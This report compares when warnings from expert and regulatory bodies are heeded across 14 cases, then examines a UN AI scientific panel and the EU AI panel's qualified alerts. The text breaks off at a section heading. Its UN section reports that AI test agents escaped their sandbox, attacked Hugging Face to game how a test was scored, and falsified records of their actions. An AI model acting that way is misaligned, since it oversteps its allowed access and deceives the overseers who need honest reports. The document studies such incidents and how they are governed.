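The table compares 14 warnings and recommendations, from nine warning bodies, on features that might explain why addressees heeded some and not others. "Independent" means the addressee had no seat on the warning body. "Easy to adopt" means the measure was fairly cheap and within the addressee's mandate. "Earlier harm" means the danger, or a smaller version of it, had already hurt people or markets. All 14 were public, so the table has no column for publication.

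| Case | Duty to reply | Power of direction | Stated measure | Independent | Good data | Easy to adopt | Earlier harm | Heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU housing warnings, 2016 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly not |
| EU housing recommendations, 2019 and 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| UK limit on large mortgages, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
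| UK warning on forced sales by pension funds, 2018 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| UK minimum resilience for LDI funds, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| US money market funds, 2012 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| ADS-B In for US aircraft, 2008 to 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Washington helicopter route, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
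| US combustible dust, 2006 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Japanese tsunami assessment, 2002 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| US Academy on CFCs, 1976 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ozone treaty panels, from 1989 | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| WHO on H1N1 flu, 2009 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Starting | Yes |
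| WHO on the coronavirus, January 2020 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Starting | Late |

Anyone who fills in a table like this already knows how each case ended, which can bias the scores, especially for "easy to adopt". Still, that column shows the clearest pattern. The recipients of the warnings mostly or fully adopted all four easy measures, but did not fully adopt any of the three hard ones.

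### Duties, powers and specific requests

Recipients heeded two of the five recommendations that came with a duty to reply, and four of the nine cases without one. Comparisons between similar bodies are better evidence than these counts, but they also give the duty little support. European countries did more after the Systemic Risk Board's recommendations than after its warnings, but the recommendations also named measures and set deadlines. The two American investigators have similar rights to a reply, but both failed for years to get their most expensive requests adopted. In Victoria, organisations accepted about the same share of coroners' advice before and after they had to answer it. The evidence for a duty to reply is mixed, and there is no good evidence that it works by itself.

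The cases in the table can't show whether a power to direct regulators helps, because only the US Council had anything close to one. The evidence for it is Edge and Liang's cross-country finding that countries with the strongest financial committees used the countercyclical buffer most. That support is weak because so few countries used the buffer at all. Such a power also doesn't help a body that underestimates the danger, as the UK committee did in 2018.

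None of the three warnings that did not state a measure had much effect. The closest comparison is between the UK committee's vague warning in 2018 and its specific request in 2023, but it is unreliable because the bond market crisis happened in between.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress set up to advise on cyber defence, made more specific proposals than most expert bodies. It turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Nine months after its March 2020 report, Congress put 22 of its provisions into the annual defence bill, according to FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025). The drafting doesn't fully explain this result, because the commission also had members who sat on the relevant congressional committees.

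Most of the contrasts between cases suggest that warnings work better when they ask for specific measures, but the evidence is mixed. The requests for a dust rule and for ADS-B In were specific, yet they went unmet for years. Specific requests can also backfire. King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union* reports that many charities and campaign groups that warned about war damaged their reputation for good analysis by making recommendations that officials considered unrealistic. It advises such groups to leave out recommendations in some cases.

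### Cost, mandate and data

The best-supported feature of warnings that led to action is that the recipient could bear the burden of the measure and was responsible for taking it. Several comparisons involve the same warning body with the same powers, but measures that were easier or harder to adopt. European governments that accepted higher bank capital mostly refused binding limits on borrowers. The ozone treaty's members phased out CFCs faster than planned but gave strawberry growers years of exemptions for methyl bromide. Recipients of NTSB recommendations changed manuals and procedures much more readily than the FAA wrote expensive rules.

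Low cost does not guarantee that regulators will act. For more than a decade, the FAA refused its own controllers' requests for inexpensive measures on the helicopter route. Costs can also fall after a warning, because a new rule can give companies a reason to develop substitutes, as happened with CFCs. A warning body may achieve more by finding a cheaper measure than by repeating the case for an expensive one.

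The evidence that access to data helps get warnings heeded is mixed, and it comes from individual cases. The UK committee lacked data on pooled pension funds in 2018, while the scientists who noticed the rise in CFC-11 had their own measurements. These cases support the view that good data help experts see a danger, but they don't show that good data make the recipients of a warning act. The Chemical Safety Board's study of past dust explosions did not persuade OSHA to finish its rule.

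### Who gives the warning

How independent the warning bodies were does little to explain which warnings their recipients heeded. The heads of the regulators that quickly adopted the UK's mortgage limit had helped to write it. The executive branch also held four of the 14 seats on the Solarium Commission. Suzanne Spaulding, a member of the commission, told FDD that commissions usually work in secret, and that agencies then spend months studying the report until the administration is nearly over.

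Research on foreign policy gives a reason insiders might do better. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) compares how three states and three international organisations dealt with warnings about four conflicts. The study is qualitative and gives no overall success rate, but it challenges the common view that governments ignore good warnings because they lack the political will to act.

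Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), argues that earlier researchers had counted too many documents as warnings. Most of the reports officials received about foreign countries either were not labelled as warnings, hedged the warning, or buried it among routine news. Officials may not have realised that anyone was warning them. The Bank of England's 2018 report hedged its warning about forced sales in much the same way.

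Meyer and colleagues identify six factors that matter most:

- how hard the conflict is to diagnose
- how much the government has at stake in the country
- the ability and credibility of warners inside the government
- whether a few credible outsiders are also pressing the point
- how many other problems compete for attention
- what policy the government already favours

According to King's College London, the same research project found that who gave a warning mattered far more than how it was worded. The most persuasive people were senior officials who had recently been in the country and whom the recipients saw as part of their own group. Formal watch-lists had less effect than reports from journalists or respected groups such as the International Crisis Group.

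This fits Japan's experience in 2002, when the nuclear regulator listened to TEPCO, which it dealt with all the time, and never heard the seismologists' case directly. But the regulator trusted the wrong people. Familiarity makes a warning more persuasive whether or not it is right. The evidence therefore doesn't show that making a warning body independent gets its warnings heeded. There are still good reasons to want independence, because a member who is also a recipient of the warnings may stop an inconvenient one before anyone hears it.

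There is better evidence that agreement among the experts matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote before it decides whether a company can sell a new drug, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. It did so more often when the members were divided, and more often on safety measures than on approvals. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest were not associated with departures.

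The FDA was only slightly more likely to overrule a favourable committee vote than an unfavourable one. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), it was stricter than the committee after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. Three-quarters of its departures were in the more restrictive direction mainly because committees vote yes much more often than no, so the FDA has more yes votes to overrule.

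A later study seems to find the opposite tendency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA followed 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared with its decisions, or 88%. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, while only 5 of the 147 they had supported were not approved.

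Most of this difference comes from how long the researchers waited after each vote. After one year, the FDA had followed 85% of the positive votes on new drugs and 88% of the negative ones. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, the median delay was 700 days, which gave the company time to produce new evidence. The two studies give no strong reason to think the FDA is consistently stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

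The 88% figure probably overstates the advisers' influence. Daval and colleagues point out that committees may be predicting what the FDA already intended to do, or that the FDA may set up the meeting to favour the result it wants. The FDA also chooses when to convene a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

In 2025 the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings and went against three of the votes, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. At the old rate, three or more departures in seven meetings would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of a change. The fall in meetings is more serious. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug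 centre, said of expert panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". The FDA can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The FAA doesn't have that option, because the NTSB can send it recommendations without being asked.

### Follow-up and prepared responses

Every warning in the table was public, so the cases can't show whether publication helps. The best evidence on this question is the Victorian survey, in which organisations often gave their reputation as a reason for acting. But the ESRB's housing recommendations were public, and several governments still refused the parts they disliked.

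Following up on recommendations has a mixed record. The 9/11 Commission lobbied for its proposals long after it had closed and got several of them into law. Harold Brown, who helped lead a 1990s commission on the intelligence agencies, admitted in an interview with the political scientist Jordan Tama, "We didn't make a big push". *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) discusses both examples in its reviews of Tama's work. But the NTSB kept asking for recorders on small commercial aircraft and for ADS-B In, without success until the Washington crash made ADS-B In a political issue.

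The two WHO alarms have identical scores on every feature in the table but different outcomes, so something else must explain why governments acted faster in 2009 than in 2020. One difference is that before 2009 some governments had signed flu vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. No vaccine existed for the new coronavirus in January 2020, so governments had no such contracts, and each had to work out a response after the alarm.

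In the ozone and FDA cases too, experts advise people who already have a decision to make. The parties to the ozone treaty must review their controls at least every four years, and the FDA has to rule on a company's application whatever its committee advises.

A response prepared in advance can also go wrong. Many governments later tried to get out of their flu contracts. The evidence on prepared responses is mixed, because it comes from a few individual cases and one of them includes an expensive mistake.

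### Does it take a disaster?

The best numbers on disasters come from Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), which covers all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. These were temporary panels that had only advisory power and included at least one private citizen. Tama separated crisis commissions, which the government created in response to a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which it created to advance a policy goal when there had been no disaster or scandal.

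Tama then extended the data to 2009, which brought the total to 55 commissions. For each one, Tama identified the key recommendations, meaning those that received the most attention in its report, and checked whether the government had adopted them within two years. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff, 2019) reports that the government at least partly adopted 71% of the key recommendations from crisis commissions and 48% of those from agenda commissions. It fully adopted 56% and 31%, respectively.

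Crisis commissions still did better when Tama controlled for other differences. Commissions with a narrow subject also did better, as did those created by the executive branch, which can appoint members faster than Congress. As a second measure, Tama asked officials and commission members to rate each commission's impact from one to five. The median was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, even though Congress created it and its subject was broad.

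Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, doubted some of these ratings. The ratings rested on two to 20 interviews per commission, with a median of six. A commission on terrorism scored 3.08 although the government had adopted none of its main recommendations after a year and a half. The intelligence commission on which Johnson had worked scored only 2.78, despite what he considered quiet but useful changes inside the agencies. Johnson's own involvement may have affected his view, but the small samples are still a problem.

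Tama also measured whether the government adopted a proposal, not whether anyone carried it out properly. Amy Zegart, another political scientist, used the stricter test of implementation and found that intelligence commissions achieved very little in the 1990s. The period also affected her result, because few of those commissions followed a major crisis.

Governments decide when to appoint a commission, which is the bigger difficulty in judging whether warnings are heeded. After a disaster, they may already intend to make changes, and a commission that recommends those changes will get a high score without having caused them.

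The Hart-Rudman Commission helps with this problem because its proposals stayed the same while conditions changed. In January 2001 it warned that a direct attack on American citizens at home was likely within 25 years and proposed a homeland security agency. The new administration largely ignored it. The attacks of 11 September followed eight months later, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security from about 22 organisations with 180,000 employees. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) quotes a congressional aide who believed that the department would not exist without the commission. The attacks clearly led Congress to act, and the commission influenced what it did.

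Erik Dahl, another of the reviewers, links this to earlier research showing that crises lead to reform most easily when a proposal is already on the agenda. A warning body can therefore do useful work years before anyone acts on its proposals. But Congress may adopt a poor proposal because it happens to be ready, and Tama did not set out to judge whether the adopted reforms were good.

The Solarium Commission shows that a commission can succeed without a disaster. Within two years, Congress and the executive branch had implemented 58% of its 82 recommendations at least in part, about ten percentage points more than the 48% average for agenda commissions when partial adoption counts. FDD mentions the 58% soon after a lower average, 31%, which covers full adoption only. The comparison with 48% is loose, because Tama counted only each commission's main proposals and FDD houses the project that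 tracks this commission's results. Some of the progress came after serious cyberattacks on the software company SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline, although Congress had passed the first 22 provisions before either attack became public.

In several of the earlier cases, regulators also acted before harm occurred. The United States banned most CFC sprays before anyone had detected ozone loss, and the UK limited large mortgages during a recovery. Fourteen countries raised the countercyclical buffer to guard against crises that might never come. In these cases the measure was cheap, or the authority already had the power to take it. Expensive or unpopular measures are rarer without a disaster, but Austria and Luxembourg adopted binding mortgage limits, and countries agreed to the 1987 ozone treaty before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

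The evidence suggests that earlier harm makes action more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Harm helped bring about the UK's new minimum for LDI funds, the closure of the Washington helicopter route and the deal in Congress on ADS-B In. But after the Imperial Sugar explosion, OSHA started work on a dust rule and then dropped it. Money market funds needed a second rescue 12 years after the first. Even after a crisis, the government did not adopt 29% of the key recommendations in Tama's data.

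### What these comparisons cannot show

Fourteen cases are far too few to separate the effects of seven features. If each feature could only be present or absent, there would be 128 combinations, and 14 cases can cover at most 14 of them. The features also tend to occur together. A disaster usually brings better data, a more specific request and a more willing regulator, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

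The cases are also well known, many of them because of a disaster. Suppose regulators act on 50 of 100 warnings and ignore the other 50, and disaster follows five of the ignored ones. A historian who starts from the disasters will find five warnings, all ignored, and will miss the 45 that regulators safely ignored and most of the 50 they acted on. Such a collection can show how a regulator came to ignore a warning, but not how often ignoring one was a mistake.

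The cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. The UK committee wrote its 2023 recommendation because its 2018 warning had failed, and the ESRB made recommendations to countries that had responded poorly to its warnings. Congress partly modelled the Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB. Critics of the 2009 flu alarm may have made WHO more hesitant in 2014. Even the 58 countries in Edge and Liang's study are not fully independent, because many built their committees after the same financial crisis.

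The larger studies avoid some of these problems, but one can't rank the warning bodies by their success rates. The FDA's 88% measures how often it agreed with votes it had asked for, while the NTSB's and Victoria's rates measure something else. Tama's percentages may also be too high for rules that impose costs on the public, since Tama notes that national security reforms don't usually affect most Americans directly, which makes them easier to pass than spending cuts or tax increases.

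A single case can still disprove a general rule. The ban on CFC sprays shows that governments sometimes act without a disaster, and the failed dust rule shows that a duty to reply doesn't guarantee action. But a few cases can't provide a reliable estimate of how much any feature raises the chance that regulators will heed the next warning.

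## The UN scientific panel on AI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little or no human help. On 21 September, a new UN panel of scientists published a warning based on the incident. The same day, leaders and ministers from 20 countries called for tighter control of frontier AI, and in November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The break-in explains these responses better than the panel's warning does, although they look like a quick success for the panel.

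### What the panel can and can't do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call for candidates and propose 40 for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

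The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, according to the United Nations. In March they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It publishes one report a year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when it considers them necessary. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can issue warnings but not recommendations. The resolution gives it no right to demand data from companies, and no regulator, government or company has to reply to the panel.

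The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days. The co-chairs write a summary, but governments don't have to decide anything there. The ozone treaty, by contrast, requires its members to review their controls regularly. The AI panel's future is also uncertain, because the General Assembly may reconsider its mandate in the session that starts in September 2027.

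Bengio also leads an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The UK government ran the secretariat for its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Bengio presented the first full edition ahead of a February 2025 summit in Paris (Free Malaysia Today, *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, 2025). Like the UN panel, the report summarises evidence without prescribing policy. It focuses on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm, while the panel must also cover AI's benefits. The panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly, which may give it more influence in countries that had little part in the earlier summits.

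Both bodies gave general warnings before the break-in. At a session on the safety report in February 2026, Bengio singled out the rise of agents that can work for long periods, use the internet and interact with each other (Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)). The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, found that reliable methods of controlling AI were lacking (UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026)). The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next evening, the agents that would attack Hugging Face set up the message board they used to coordinate.

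### The break-in and METR's investigation

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards switched off so that the results would show their full abilities (OpenAI's technical report). The agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible (80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*).

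OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

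Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

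OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, which excluded earlier incidents and the later attack on its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they said it had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

They also admitted worrying that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some judgement calls during drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because it can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation. METR has since said that investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR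 urges independent root cause investigations*).

The most useful early warning came from inside OpenAI. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. The FAA made a similar mistake with its records of close passes before the Washington collision. The UN panel could not have warned anyone about the May escapes, because it had no right to see OpenAI's data.

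### What the panel concluded

The panel published its first thematic brief two months after OpenAI's admission, which is quick for an international body. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and other research, and gathered no evidence of its own about the break-in.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws the immediate lesson that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. The panel was more worried about training. It concluded that current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. This can start with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. More capable agents may be better at finding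 and concealing such loopholes, so better security alone would not solve the problem.

Three weeks earlier, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already made this point publicly, reporting researchers' view that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. The panel mainly put the evidence together and gave it the authority of a UN body.

The panel also described a systemic risk, although it did not use that term. A failure at one company can spread to other organisations and countries, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. That is a good reason to have an international panel, but this one sees only what companies choose to disclose.

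### How the panel handled uncertainty

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It distinguished what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents. The UN's summary of the panel's brief calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to losing control. The brief itself, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It notes that some experts find human extinction plausible while others consider it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

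The panel also said that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. That was a sensible precaution, since TEPCO had used uncertainty about the tsunami risk as a reason to wait.

But a government still needs some idea of the probability to decide what a precaution is worth. Suppose an international system for reporting AI incidents costs $50 million a year and would avert 1% of the damage from a $100 billion accident. The system is worth its cost if the annual chance of such an accident is above 5%. Ministers therefore need to know whether the panel thinks the chance is nearer 0.1% or 20%, though they don't need an exact figure. If the members' estimates differ that widely, publishing them would not settle the matter, but it would show ministers how much the experts disagree.

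The press release was more alarming than this careful approach suggests. It said "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and the UN's own news story, Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), also opened with "unravelling". The break-in alone can't support such a broad claim, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. OpenAI says the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The panel would presumably reply that future agents may understand such guardrails and plan around them, which is a reasonable concern but a prediction. WHO had similar trouble with the word "pandemic" in 2009.

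The panel reviewed methods from aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and presented them as options for governments rather than recommendations. This follows its mandate, but it makes the brief easy to ignore, because no particular government or company has to accept or refuse anything.

### The case for blaming the company

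The best-developed criticism of the brief comes from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026). *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* argues that the panel misread the incident and that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules, they argue, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They think the panel drew attention away from OpenAI by treating this as a problem with the model. They would rather hold companies liable, which would not require governments to take a side on contested predictions of catastrophe.

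They also object to reading the agents' written reasoning as if a human had written it. The panel included a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "try" don't imply a humanlike mind, but they think the panel ignored it elsewhere, for example by describing agents that "willingly" made sacrifices for the group.

The events of May support their view of OpenAI's oversight. The panel also agreed that basic security had failed and that the agents' behaviour followed from corporate choices. But the brief mentions several limits to liability. It can be hard to prove what caused the harm or what counts as reasonable care, and the losses may be too large for one company to pay. The practical problem also doesn't depend on whether agents have minds. Hundreds of them took part in an attack nobody had asked for, and a company liable for that still has to find out how to prevent it. Poor oversight explains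 how the agents got out, but they may have tried to because of the way OpenAI trained them.

### Conflicts of interest on the panel

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement doesn't necessarily mean anyone broke the rules. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and to keep doing so once appointed. It doesn't bar people with conflicts, require the UN to publish their disclosures, or tell members when to stay out of a discussion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules and adopted a vague resolution instead. By contrast,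 all member governments of the UN's climate panel jointly decide its rules on conflicts of interest.

Some possible conflicts of interest were public from the start. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that the members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a research scientist at Microsoft. Google competes with OpenAI, and Microsoft is a major investor in it. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI, so he has a professional interest in the technical problem that the brief emphasises. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

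These ties don't show that the brief is biased, or which way any bias would go. An expert with links to AI companies might play down the danger or exaggerate how powerful the technology is. The panel was hard on OpenAI, and its account of the incident matches METR's. But in July, before anyone knew about the break-in, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it secured its independence.

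According to the UN's press release on the brief, the panel's secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. This helps protect against political interference but does nothing about ties to donors or employers. The AI panel could avoid the kind of suspicion WHO faced over H1N1 by publishing every member's declaration of interests and naming who worked on each brief.

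### What the warning changed

The table lists the main public responses to the break-in or the brief in 2026 and what probably caused each one.

| Date | Response | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| July to early September | OpenAI's safety plan, an industry pledge, questions from the US Congress and a Senate bill | The break-in |
| 21 September | Call by 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | The break-in and earlier plans |
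| 22 September | US rejection of international control of AI | Earlier US policy |
| 9 November | Paris Declaration | The break-in and earlier talks, perhaps with some indirect help from the panel |

The first responses came before the brief, so it can't have caused them. They include the most concrete change so far, OpenAI's plans in its August technical report to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its agents' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents.

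The September call is the easiest response to misread because it came out on the same day as the brief. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

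The call refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission, but it doesn't mention the panel or the brief. The 22 signatories could hardly have agreed on the text in the few hours after the brief appeared, and the call's demands go well beyond what the panel proposed. Some governments may have seen a draft of the brief. Bengio is probably one of the "leading scientists" whose warnings the call cites, but he had been giving such warnings for years. Some signatories also had their own plans. Canada's prime minister, for example, had recently discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders (BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)).

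On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Neither the break-in nor the brief seems to have changed the government's position, which matters because OpenAI and several other leading developers are American.

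The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the most detailed promises. The signatories, which include OpenAI and Hugging Face, agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. That promise is directly relevant to the break-in, which happened during an internal test.

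The declaration credits several earlier agreements and meetings, the September call, and a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, but not the panel. Bengio spoke at that meeting two days after the brief came out, however, so the panel may have had some influence that way. Like the brief, the declaration warns that AI risks cross borders and that no country or company can manage them alone. But the call had already asked for shared incident reports, so the governments didn't need the brief for that idea.

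The declaration also had narrower support than the call. Only five of the 20 countries behind the call signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom also signed, but the US government, Google and Meta did not. Phrases such as "where appropriate" qualify many of the promises, and the text sets no deadlines or penalties.

None of these responses shows that anyone heeded the brief. But governments have had less than three months to respond, so it is too early to call the brief a failure. Its main formal audience is the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting must consult governments on shared priorities for AI, which will give the panel its first real chance to influence what governments agree on.

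## The EU scientific panel on AI and its qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel on AI can send formal warnings, called qualified alerts, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Nobody has to respond to the UN panel, but the Office must consider these alerts. Within two weeks of receiving one, it must decide whether to use its powers over the company concerned. It can also close the alert, and the rules do not expressly require it to explain why.

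The panel has had members only since June 2026, and there is no public record of an alert. Its main contribution has been less formal. In the autumn it helped write the questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### What an alert can be about

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

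Alerts about classification are meant to catch powerful models that the Commission doesn't know about or that a company has failed to report, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which reprints one of the Act's explanatory notes. The Act presumes a model is this powerful if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Ten thousand chips that each do 400 trillion operations a second would pass that mark in 29 days. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

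The Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than usual. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which suits warnings about things that have never happened. "Concrete identifiable risk" is more demanding. A company could argue that a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster isn't concrete, much as TEPCO argued that nobody had recorded a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The Act does not say how likely or severe a risk has to be.

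An alert must name a contact at the company that provides the model and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add any other information it considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself. It can propose a remedy but does not have to, so an alert is a warning and not a recommendation.

Alerts must name a model and a company, so they are poorly suited to problems that affect the whole industry. The UN panel was most worried about training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The EU panel could raise this concern in an alert only by explaining why such methods make a particular model dangerous.

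### The vote and the two-week deadline

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires "at least a simple majority of the members" to approve an alert. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes however many members vote. If 20 members don't vote, it needs 31 of the other 40, or 78%. A European Systemic Risk Board warning needs only a majority of the voting members present.

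The panel's rules of procedure may include voting by silence, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel could use this for alerts, 31 votes would be much easier to get.

The panel sends alerts through a secure online system, where it can also correct or withdraw them. The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate each alert and decide whether to take any measures, much less than the 90 days the US Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB.

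The Office has two weeks to decide, starting from the day it receives a "complete" alert. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the information arrives. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the Office asks a question on 14 March, and the panel answers on 24 March. On the most natural reading, the two weeks start again and the new deadline is 7 April. The regulation doesn't limit how many times the Office can do this, and it sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

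The wording is also unclear about who must answer. It refers to the "requesting member" of the panel and to substantiating "the request", but an alert comes from a majority of the panel and isn't a request. The drafters seem to have reused the almost identical text of the article on information requests.

Some way of pausing the deadline is reasonable, because two weeks is a short time to check a technical claim about a model and the Office has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But an overworked regulator could also use questions to put off a difficult decision.

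### The measures that can follow

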